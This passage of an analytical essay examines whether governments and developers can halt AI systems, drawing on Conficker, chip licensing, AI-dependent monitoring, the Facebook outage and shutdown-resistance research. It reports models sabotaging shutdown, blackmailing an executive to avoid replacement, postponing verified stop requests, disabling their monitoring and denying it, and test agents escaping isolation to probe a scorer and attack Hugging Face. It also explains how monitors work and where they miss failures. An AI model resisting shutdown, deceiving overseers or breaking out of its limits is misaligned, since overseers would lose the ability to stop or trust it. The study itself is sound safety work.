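A coalition largely cut the makers of the Conficker worm off from it, but the copies remained. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million computers still infected six years later, although the makers had long ago abandoned them. National campaigns to help people clean their machines had made no visible difference.

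The Conficker worm is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to erase every copy of a model. It survived even though a free repair was available and the owners of infected computers had no reason to keep it. People who have downloaded a model usually want it. But Conficker lasted because it was small and ran unnoticed on old office computers, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs eight expensive accelerators and somebody to look after them. The comparison fits small models much better, and would fit best if AI systems learned to copy themselves.

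The coalition's partial success is more encouraging. It left the copies in place but stopped their makers from using them together. A halt would be a similar partial success if it stopped providers from serving a model, even if some people still held or ran copies.

### What control over hardware can achieve

Copies of an AI system need chips to run, which is the best reply to the worry about copying. Barnett and colleagues regard computing hardware as the main point of intervention for a halt. A few dozen advanced factories make most of the relevant chips, and a government can track the chips from there to the data centres that buy them. A site that draws tens of megawatts is also hard to hide.

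In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the measures needed for a halt by how ready the technology was. They gave the highest grade, meaning no technological hurdle, to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting what happens inside them. Deciding which data centres need watching got the middle grade because it would take significant effort. They gave the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype existed, to controls built into chips, restrictions on consumer computers, and models designed to run only on particular hardware. A stolen copy of such a model would be useless to most thieves.

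These grades suggest that governments could already stop a model from being a mass service, if enough of them cooperated. They could do much less about someone running a private copy. Eight accelerators fit in one machine, and a rule covering every machine of that size would also apply to universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. Someone who rents the machine is easier to stop, because the cloud firm can end the rental if it knows what the customer is running.

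Whether a private copy matters depends on the danger the halt is meant to prevent. One machine handling 64 requests at a time can't replace a service with millions of users, so a halt meant to stop widespread misuse could still work if a few copies kept running. But a criminal group looking for software flaws may need only one machine.

In a 2024 proposal that Perez describes, Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest putting the control inside the chip. Each chip would contain a security module and need a licence key that expires. Machines usually run until someone stops them, but these chips would work only while their licences were valid. An authority could therefore halt a chip by declining to renew its licence, even if nobody knew where the chip was.

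How quickly a halt took effect would depend heavily on the length of the licence. With a 30-day licence, a chip renewed the day before a halt would run for another 29 days, and the average chip for about 15. A one-day licence would stop chips much sooner, but a fault in the renewal system could then stop hospitals' and banks' computers within a day, and the system would be an obvious target for attackers.

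Another limitation is that a licence of this kind switches off the whole chip, so halting one model would mean halting everything else on the same hardware. It does not affect chips that manufacturers have already sold without the module. As Perez observes, its value also depends on who decides whether to renew it, and on what evidence. Built-in licences are a reason to think that a future halt could reach private copies of large models, but they would not help with a halt today.

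### One change for every copy

Copying also makes some halts easier, because one correction can repair every identical copy. In a 2023 Tesla recall, one software update was the remedy for 2,031,220 cars, whereas airlines had to return each 737 MAX to service individually.

A maker could use the same channel to disable a feature or stop a machine. A hosted model is even easier to change, because the developer alters installations it controls instead of having to reach each car. The next request from any user then goes to the new version. Anthropic needed to add only one new classifier to restore Fable 5 worldwide.

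A faulty update can spread just as quickly, reaching every user before anyone notices the fault, whereas mechanics who modify aircraft one at a time may find the problem on the first. Developers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of users first, but the repair then takes longer to reach everyone else.

Tesla could update its cars because they stay in contact with the company and accept its software. A downloaded model has no such connection. Its weights are only numbers, and whoever runs them chooses the program. A developer could supply a program that checks for a halt order, but a user could load the same weights into a different one. The decision to publish the weights therefore matters more than any later halt order.

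## When the means of halting AI depend on AI

Officials grounded the 737 MAX using telephones, offices and air traffic control, none of which depended on the aircraft. Halting AI may come to be different, because some of the people who would have to find a faulty AI system, stop it and repair the damage already use AI in their jobs.

If they can't do those jobs any other way, the halt has a circular dependency, because it requires the AI that is being halted. When a hospital relies on AI to read scans, a halt makes patients wait longer, but the AI still stops when somebody switches it off, and a government can decide that the halt justifies the wait. When a security team relies on AI to find a rogue agent and trace its connections, the halt itself becomes uncertain, because the team may miss part of the agent once its own AI is gone. The halt would then be incomplete, however much disruption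 the government was willing to accept.

Whether a halt creates a circular dependency depends on how much AI it covers. A team that uses one developer's model to stop another's keeps its tools if a government halts only the other model, but loses them if the government halts all general-purpose AI. The team can partly work around this by using AI to find the faulty system first and switching off its own AI last. That doesn't help with work that remains after its AI is off, or when its own AI is the model it no longer trusts.

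### The steps of a halt

To halt a system, somebody has to detect the problem, decide to act, communicate the decision, disconnect the system, confirm that it has stopped, and restore whatever the halt interrupted. The system keeps running if any of the first four steps fails. Suppose each works 98% of the time, independently of the others. Then

chance of stopping the system = 0.98⁴ ≈ 92%.

If losing AI cuts the reliability of just one step to 50%, the chance becomes

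0.98³ × 0.5 ≈ 47%.

The figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows why one step that depends on AI matters even if the other three need no AI. AI's part in each step today is roughly as follows.

| Step | What AI does now | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Screens the activity of other models and agents | Fixed limits in ordinary software, spot checks by people, reports from victims |
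| Decide | Helps prepare the evidence | People working from written criteria |
| Communicate | Very little | Nothing needed beyond telephones and radios |
| Disconnect | Very little, since ordinary software can cut off access | Staff who revoke passwords or switch off servers |
| Confirm | Searches records for activity that is still going on | People who check the records, slowly |
| Restore | Helps engineers write and test repairs | Engineers with written procedures |

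AI plays its largest role in detection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the alert procedure the company set up after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs such as data theft or unauthorized access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes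 the same rule.

An hour may pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, compared with three days between the second MAX crash and the FAA's order. OpenAI requires this monitoring when it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever anyone runs Astra, then its most capable model, with tools. The monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers.

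People could not do this work at the same speed. Perez cites a finding that the agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At one minute per message, reading them would take one person about 29 working weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the cybersecurity agencies of five countries are similarly concerned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

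A developer can make this dependence much less dangerous by making the monitored model stop automatically whenever the monitoring stops. Losing the monitoring AI then causes a halt instead of preventing one. Railways adopted this principle long ago. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge had to stop, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. OpenAI's procedure partly follows the same principle, since its staff must pause when they remain in doubt. The drawback is that a fault in the monitoring stops useful work, which is tolerable for a training run but much less so for a service that hospitals use.

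The automatic stop works only on systems whose owners have set it up. A company attacked by someone else's agent first has to find that agent, and may need AI to do so. Hugging Face's security team used its own agents to detect and stop the July intrusion. If all general-purpose AI were halted, defenders who complied would lose this help.

People still mostly decide when to halt AI. OpenAI wants to automate that decision for the worst cases, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An automatic stop creates no circular dependency as long as staff can also order a stop without it, but it becomes a problem if the company then lets go of the staff who know how to do that.

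The evidence behind a decision may also come from AI. In its safety policy of July 2026, which Perez quotes, Anthropic anticipates that once AI automates research, it may also do much of the work behind risk assessments. An official deciding whether to halt a model could then be reading a report that the same model had largely written. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence for such analyses. Outside experts who could repeat the main tests without that model would also help.

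Of the ways to halt a model, disconnecting it depends least on AI. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. That pause and the June withdrawal of Fable 5 are good evidence that a developer can stop its own models. Restarting was slower because OpenAI reviewed each workload separately, and many were still paused in mid-August.

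Confirming that everything has stopped gets little attention in law. Perez finds that the EU's AI Act specifies whom companies must notify about a dangerous system, but requires nobody to confirm that it has stopped running. A Gulf News opinion piece warns that a quiet dashboard could suggest a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, tells them what to do when OpenAI's monitoring has stopped an agent's request. They should not retry the work automatically, and they should keep the records and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. One person can manage that for one agent, but a firm that had run thousands of them would need either weeks or the help of more AI.

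### The US military's change of supplier

In late February 2026, the US military received an order to move away from Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused a demand from the Department of Defense, and a presidential ban and the order followed, all within nine days. In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim counts the refusal, the ban and the order as three shutdown mechanisms and concludes that none worked, because the military changed providers and networks and kept operating.

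The case suggests that a large institution will replace an AI supplier sooner than do without AI, as one would expect when rival models are available. Calling it a failed shutdown goes too far, because the dispute was with one company and an order to make a transition implies that the work will continue. Nobody asked the military to stop using AI altogether, so the case provides little evidence about whether it could have.

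Kim also argues that people who work with a system every day may lose the ability to keep it switched off. By the time they formally weigh the risks, they may already have found reasons to carry on. This would be a human form of circular dependency, because the operators responsible for keeping the system off would be the least willing to do so. Kim cites a survey of 301 American adults, in which AI use was associated with emotional closeness to it, and a study that followed 234 students in Singapore, whose attachment grew with habitual use. Neither tested whether anyone could keep a system switched off, and attachment to a chatbot is weak evidence of how an officer would respond to an order.

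### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

A clear practical example of a circular dependency involves an ordinary computer network. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down worldwide for six to seven hours, and Facebook's engineers needed the broken network to repair it.

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private global network called the backbone. According to Facebook (2021), its engineers often take part of the backbone offline for maintenance. On the day of the outage, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to check how much capacity was available, and it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook's tool for catching such mistakes had a bug, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*.

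The failure then spread to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. When Facebook's DNS servers lost contact with its data centres, they automatically stopped announcing the routes by which the rest of the internet could reach them. Computers outside Facebook, and many inside it, could no longer look up its addresses.

APNIC's *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* reproduces Facebook's first statement, which acknowledged that the fault had also affected many of the internal tools engineers needed to diagnose and fix it. According to APNIC (2021), a Facebook employee told NBC News that "Everyone is just sort of standing around" and that staff couldn't reach other companies' tools either.

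The company had planned for such an emergency by setting up out-of-band access, a second route to its equipment that was supposed to be separate from the main network, but that failed too. In *FB Outage AAR I* (2021), a discussion on a mailing list about outages, George Metz guessed that the engineers did not have the numerical addresses of the backup equipment to hand and expected DNS to supply them. If so, the second route was useless because it relied on the same directory as the first.

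Engineers therefore had to repair the network on site. But the outage had also disabled the company's security log-in, which locked employees out of their offices. According to news reports cited by Communications of the ACM, engineers could not get into the data centres. Facebook also feared that a sudden return to normal power use would endanger equipment, because use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

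ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* attributes the outage to the faulty command, central control over several data centres, the close link between DNS and route announcements, and the lack of separate access for repairs. Only the command was a mistake made that day, while the other three were existing features of the system that had done no visible harm until then. Most of this history rests on Facebook's own account. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* points out that this account is not an independent investigation, though the company had little reason to invent such embarrassing details.

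For AI, the Facebook case is mainly a warning about confirming a halt and restoring service. A single command stopped Facebook, and the circular dependency then obstructed the repair. It would also have obstructed any shutdown that staff had needed to carry out with the same tools during those hours. But it only delayed the engineers, who could physically reach the equipment and knew how to work it, and the services were back the same evening.

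### How a power grid restarts

Grid operators have a similar problem, but they know about it in advance. Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, they have none unless a neighbouring grid can supply it.

Operators therefore arrange for a few stations to be able to start without outside power, which is called a black start. A battery or diesel generator starts a small hydroelectric or gas-fired unit. That unit sends power along a line to a larger station, which uses it to start its pumps. The operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, so that demand doesn't exceed supply, and join neighbouring areas once their currents are in step.

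An organization that might have to halt AI could prepare in the same way. It would work out what its staff need at each step and keep at least one way to start the halt without AI. This might be a small team with printed procedures, its own telephones and physical keys to the server rooms. Like the diesel generator, the team would only need to do enough to get the next step started.

### Stopping AI that runs a physical process

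A chemical plant is dangerous to stop abruptly, so its operators use a sequenced shutdown, stopping the parts of the process in a set order. If a reaction gives off heat, for example, they might first cut the supply of ingredients, keep the cooling and stirring on until the reaction dies down, and then lower the pressure and close the remaining valves. Switching everything off at once would stop the cooling while the reaction was still producing heat.

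A plant's automatic shutdown system consists of sensors, a controller and valves. Engineers commonly design it so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. The fail-safe design worked that time, but a safety system that runs on software also needs protection from attack.

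The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk AI systems to a halt "in a safe state". Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state. For AI that runs a physical process, a reasonable definition would be that the process stays within its limits without further instructions from the AI, that a person or a simpler controller has taken over everything the AI controlled, and that none of the AI's earlier instructions is still pending.

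Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, adding 2,000 grams an hour to a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The concentration is

2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2 grams per cubic metre.

An engineer disconnects the AI in the evening, and the pump stays at its last setting. Overnight the flow falls by half, so the concentration doubles to 4 grams per cubic metre. The AI has stopped and nobody has given a wrong instruction, but the waterworks is not safe. A safer procedure would first hand the pump to a simple controller that adjusts the dose to the flow. The operator would then check the concentration, disconnect the AI and cancel any changes it had scheduled.

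This procedure is too slow if the AI is actively doing harm. Machinery standards handle the same conflict by distinguishing an immediate power cut from a controlled stop that cuts power only at the end. AI in charge of physical equipment would need both, and operators would need to know beforehand when to use each. California's rules for oil refineries are a useful model for who should decide. Any employee may recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

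The public may still face harm after the AI is safely stopped. Perez describes a scenario in which an AI system takes electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even after the AI is switched off, the plants take days to return to full production. A loss on that scale can happen without AI, as it did in early September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

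### How much of this has happened

The idea that society won't be able to halt AI because AI runs everything is largely a forecast. The evidence for it is strongest in computer security, where defenders already use AI agents. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". This is decent evidence of OpenAI's own plans but weaker evidence about everyone else, because it sells the models.

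The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is also developing a national cyber defence called Cyber Shield. Futurescot reports that it will use frontier AI to identify and respond to cyber risks across the country. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes it as a blueprint, so it is not yet evidence that the UK depends on AI for its cyber defence.

Electricity grids and telephone networks are weaker evidence for the forecast. Their operators use machine learning for jobs such as predicting demand and spotting faults, but much of this is specialized software that an order against general-purpose models would not cover. They also ran their networks for decades without machine learning.

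Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat dependence on shared models as a condition that might or might not arise. If essential institutions came to rely on the same models, they could fail together. But people who delegate work to AI may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the AI. The article analyzes possible scenarios and does not measure how dependent any institution has become.

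There seems to be no public case of a halt that failed because the people carrying it out had lost access to their AI. This is reassuring about the present, but less so because no one has attempted a large halt. The forecast that halting AI will depend on AI is quite likely to come true in security within a few years, because attackers who use AI push defenders to use it too. It is much more speculative for grids and chemical plants. Facebook's experience suggests that a company may not notice a circular dependency until something fails.

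### Ways to keep a halt independent of AI

In interim guidance on AI agents published on 20 August 2026, the NCSC says organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). The NCSC adds that, besides stopping the agent's own process, staff may have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the computers that run the model.

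Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the guidance also advises organizations to keep the agent, its supporting equipment and the model's computers separate where possible. Named people should be responsible for each agent's activity. Logs should be tamper-proof where feasible, which would help staff confirm that an agent has stopped without having to ask it. An organization may want to run its first experiments during office hours, when more people are there to intervene.

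This is sensible advice for a company that runs its own agents, but it is voluntary, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance. It also does not address a halt across many organizations at once. The strictest of its four levels of network restriction calls for no outside connection and a model hosted on the organization's own premises. Such an agent is well contained, but the developer can't switch it off remotely, so halting it depends on the local staff.

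Separate channels of communication are cheap. Telephone numbers and network addresses can be kept on paper, and doors can have mechanical keys. It is harder to keep the channels separate as people change the systems around them. Facebook believed it had a second route, but that route failed too. The only convincing test is to switch off the main system and try the other one. Perez wants governments to prepare in the same way, so that the authority in charge of a halt has a plan for acting without the systems it may order stopped.

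For AI that controls physical equipment, Perez also proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. Such a control can only deal with nearby dangers, and people have to think of using it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest that a stop button needs publicity as well as a label.

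Drills do the same for professionals. A security team could switch off all its own AI, practise stopping an agent, and time each step. Facebook said earlier drills helped it recover. But a drill can only rehearse a failure that somebody has imagined, and a team that practises once a year will be slower than one that works without AI every day.

Responders could also use a different model from the one they may have to stop, preferably on their own hardware, because two developers' models may share a data centre, as the simultaneous outages of September 2026 suggested. A different model is enough to halt one agent, one model or one developer's models, and a small one might also fall below the threshold of a broader order. In a halt of all general-purpose AI, the government would have to exempt the responders' model until the rest had stopped. Somebody would then have to switch that model off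 by hand and check without its help that nothing else was still running.

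## Systems that might resist or evade shutdown

The fifth condition behind the 737 MAX grounding was that the aircraft did nothing to defeat the order. Even Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated only because people had designed them to, so the US courts could respond by punishing people. Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and two people involved received prison sentences of 40 and 84 months, according to Perez.

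An AI system differs from a car in a grounded fleet if it responds to an attempt to stop it by taking steps that nobody planned and that make the attempt fail. Researchers call this shutdown resistance. The system only has to detect that somebody is about to stop it and act to prevent or delay this. It does not have to be conscious or fear death. It might also evade a halt by copying itself to computers that the order does not reach. The threat of prison may make developers more careful, but it has no effect on a model that is already running.

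### Why a goal might lead to shutdown resistance

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell of a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. The machine can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently good planner would have a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself.

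*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) breaks the argument into steps. For a wide range of goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays on. A system with such a goal will therefore probably try to stay on, and so will probably avoid shutdown.

A system might plausibly resist shutdown to achieve its goal, but only while part of that goal is unfinished. A model that has just answered a question can't improve the answer by running for another minute, but an agent that manages a factory's spare parts for years always has something left to do.

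The next step, that the system will try to stay on, is weaker because a system may have several goals. Thorstad points out that one of them may be respect for people's wishes. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to a system and obeying a request to stop is worth 20. Staying on would help with the task, but the system does better overall by stopping. General reasoning about goals can't settle whether training gives real systems such priorities, so that has to be tested by experiment.

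Thorstad also objects that the argument doesn't show that systems would resist shutdown when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would frustrate many goals too. He needs to consider such extreme cases because he is testing the claim that AI could destroy humanity, but the argument about halting AI doesn't depend on them. A government might order a halt over a series of cyberattacks, and the order would fail if the systems resisted it, even if they would have accepted shutdown to prevent human extinction.

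The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the worry a mathematical form in 2024. In his model, somebody may press a shutdown button, and the system can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose a system values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. With some invented probabilities, its choices look like this:

| What the system does | Chance of a press | Expected value |
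|---|---|---|
| Tries to prevent a press | 10% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.0 |
| Tries to cause a press | 90% | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

According to Thornley's first theorem, any system that meets six conditions will interfere with its shutdown button whenever it prefers one outcome, pressed or unpressed, to the other. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if its preference is reversed. Five of the conditions are familiar requirements of consistent choice. For example, a system that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The sixth is that the system cares only about what happens afterwards, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. According to Perez, Thornley's theorems also show that systems will often interfere even when they must give something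 up to do so, and that patience, which makes an agent more useful, can strengthen the incentive to interfere.

Thorstad's reply concentrates on the sixth condition. In Thornley's model, nobody has yet told the system to shut down, and Thorstad argues that a request could change its behavior. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something revolting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request would be evidence that carrying on is harmful. It would also make tampering an act of disobedience, which a system that values people's wishes would avoid. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem describes the systems people will build, but not a reason to expect those systems to comply, because it assumes that training has already taught them to care about such requests.

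Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published another theorem in 2023, about situations that a system never met in training. They describe cases in which most of the goals the system could have learned would favour staying on. Their result assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, however strange its consequences in other situations. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because he has never seen one before, and AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. But they do so imperfectly, and the results of shutdown experiments vary widely between kinds of task.

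### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell led Russell and two other colleagues in publishing a model called the off-switch game, which describes when a system would have reason to let a person stop it. The system aims to do what is good for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, or propose the act and let the person veto it.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the system acts at once, the expected value is

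0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, and the person always vetoes bad acts and allows good ones, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is worth 4 more than going ahead, because the person has information the system lacks. A system that is certain the act is worth +10 expects 10 whether it waits or goes ahead, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the person wrongly vetoes one good act in ten, that system expects only 9 from waiting and does better by going ahead.

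The same reasoning covers the cases in between. Let *p* be the system's confidence that the act is good, and let *q* be the chance that the person judges correctly, whether the act is good or bad. Then

value of acting at once = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1),

value of waiting = 10*pq* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 10(*p* + *q* − 1).

Waiting is better only if *q* is greater than *p*, so the system has reason to accept a veto only when it considers the person's judgement more reliable than its own. If the person is right 80% of the time, a system that is 60% confident has an expected value of 4 from waiting and 2 from acting. For a system that is 95% confident, the expected values are 7.5 from waiting and 9 from acting.

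The game is reassuring about systems that know their limits, but *p* measures a system's confidence, which can be misplaced. A system that is confidently wrong most needs stopping but has the least reason to wait. Thorstad's point that a shutdown request is evidence of harm has the same weakness, since a system that is already certain will hardly change its estimate. Conitzer adds that the person must also act on a correct judgement, and may be tempted to leave a profitable system running. The game also assumes that the system's goal is the person's good, which developers can't yet guarantee.

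### Experiments on shutdown resistance

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. They gave AI models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Perez, they ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs.

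Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers said that this instruction took priority over every other. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over anything the user types.

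One objection is that the models were confused. They had been told to finish the problems and then that they would be shut down, but not which mattered more. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation. Resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. If they had been trying to survive, this news should have made them resist more.

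The objection is convincing about motive but less reassuring about whether a halt would work. Omohundro argued that a system will resist shutdown in order to finish its task, and the models in the original experiment may have done that. Someone ordering a halt in an emergency may also write an ambiguous message, and an agent that misreads it will still keep running.

Anthropic's researchers tested models in a fictional company, giving them emails that revealed that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Five leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to pressure the models, so the results show that the models are capable of blackmail but don't measure how often they would do it at work.

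*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used less extreme situations. A language model wrote scenarios with nothing malicious in them, such as hospital staff waiting for summaries of patients' records. A model then judged whether each of 21 agents had reasoned or acted in a risky way, and people checked its judgements. Perez reports a rate of 15.8% for resisting shutdown, among the lowest for any motive, compared with 26.0% for saving effort. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because the benchmark's scenarios give an agent a possible motive to misbehave and most everyday work doesn't.

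The newest results come from Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, who tested seven models from 2026. They also addressed a problem with earlier experiments, which is that an agent reading an order to stop can't tell whether it comes from the operator or from an attacker. Their agents could check a digital signature on the request. The researchers took recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted one of six stop requests at one of ten points, and recorded what each model did next. With 50 recordings from each of three collections, this made

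7 models × 150 recordings × 6 requests × 10 points = 63,000 tests.

The models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests, depending on the collection. The highest rates were on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. On this collection, the researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another with false stop requests hidden in files that the agent read. The agent should keep working when it reads a false request.

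| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

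When shutdown requests are unsigned, a model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for an attacker. Gemini ignored few genuine requests but obeyed most of the false ones. Fable 5 obeyed almost none of the false requests, but it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Some apparent shutdown resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, and signing the requests removes much of it.

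Letting a model check that a shutdown request is genuine doesn't eliminate all resistance. In one collection, made up of real developers' sessions with AI, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In the other two collections, the model usually issued its next command without refusing the request. A monitor that looked only for open refusals would miss most of these failures.

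Models may behave better when they can recognize a test, so Biyani and colleagues used two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from one. The estimates averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmark collections, but 0.79 for the tests built on developers' sessions. Transcripts of genuine use averaged 0.81, so the tests built on developers' sessions looked no more artificial than real work. The 1.4% failure rate on those tests is therefore the most informative of the three.

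At that rate, a company that sent a signed stop request to 1,000 agents would expect about 14 of them to carry on. It would expect about 61 if all of them ran on Qwen, and close to zero if they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, neither of which failed in this collection.

These tests leave out some of the more worrying possibilities. The researchers tested only what happens after a request arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending the request would have had a perfect score. All the tasks involved software, and the models were pursuing goals that somebody had just given them. A harmful goal acquired in training might produce more resistance.

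### Why an output is not yet an action

Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands the models issued, so they measured only what the models proposed to do. Outside the laboratory, too, such a command has no effect until the agent program runs it, and the operator can stop that program without the model's cooperation. Anthropic did not ask Fable 5 to stop when it withdrew the model in June.

Most of the resistance in these experiments therefore threatens only halts that depend on the agent's cooperation. The 14 agents that ignored the company's message would stop if somebody shut down the servers they ran on. Perez concludes that a halt must rely on controls the agent can't alter or avoid. Better instructions and training would reduce how often anyone needed those controls.

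Such controls depend on what permissions the system has. An agent with administrator rights over its own server can issue commands that change the controls, and the agent program will execute them. A model might also deceive its operators, for example by persuading them that an alarm was false, so that they see no reason to halt it. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their own monitoring and then denied it, in one case maintaining the denial in over 85% of follow-up questions.

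### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The roughly 1,200 agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing its source, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day. Investigators from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

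In Perez's account, the agents broke through limits that confined them, apparently to get a better result in the test rather than to ensure their own survival. The account includes no order to stop that they disobeyed, so Perez goes too far in taking the incident as proof that AI systems acting strategically against their own halting are "no longer confined to the laboratory". Hugging Face also stopped the agents without help from OpenAI or the agents themselves. This is mildly encouraging, since it shows that the victim of an attack can end it even when nobody knows who is responsible.

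The incident raises more concern about finding the right system to halt. An order to halt a test reaches only the agents that are where the operator thinks they are. For a week after the attack ended, a regulator who wanted to halt the system responsible would not have known which company to call. After the MAX crashes, everyone knew from the first hour whose aircraft had come down.

The agents' behaviour also fits the better-supported part of the theory. Explaining it does not require assuming a drive to survive, because a system that pursues a narrow goal hard enough may treat a safety barrier as one more obstacle, and it could treat a halt the same way.

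### Self-replication

A system that had escaped its operator's control would be harder to stop if it could also copy itself. People can already copy models whose weights they have. To do this without human help, a system would have to obtain its own weights, find suitable computers, start a copy and keep it running.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could create working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them an agent program for the purpose, and the models already had access to their weights. The experiment therefore tested copying, but not the harder task of escaping from a developer that guards its weights.

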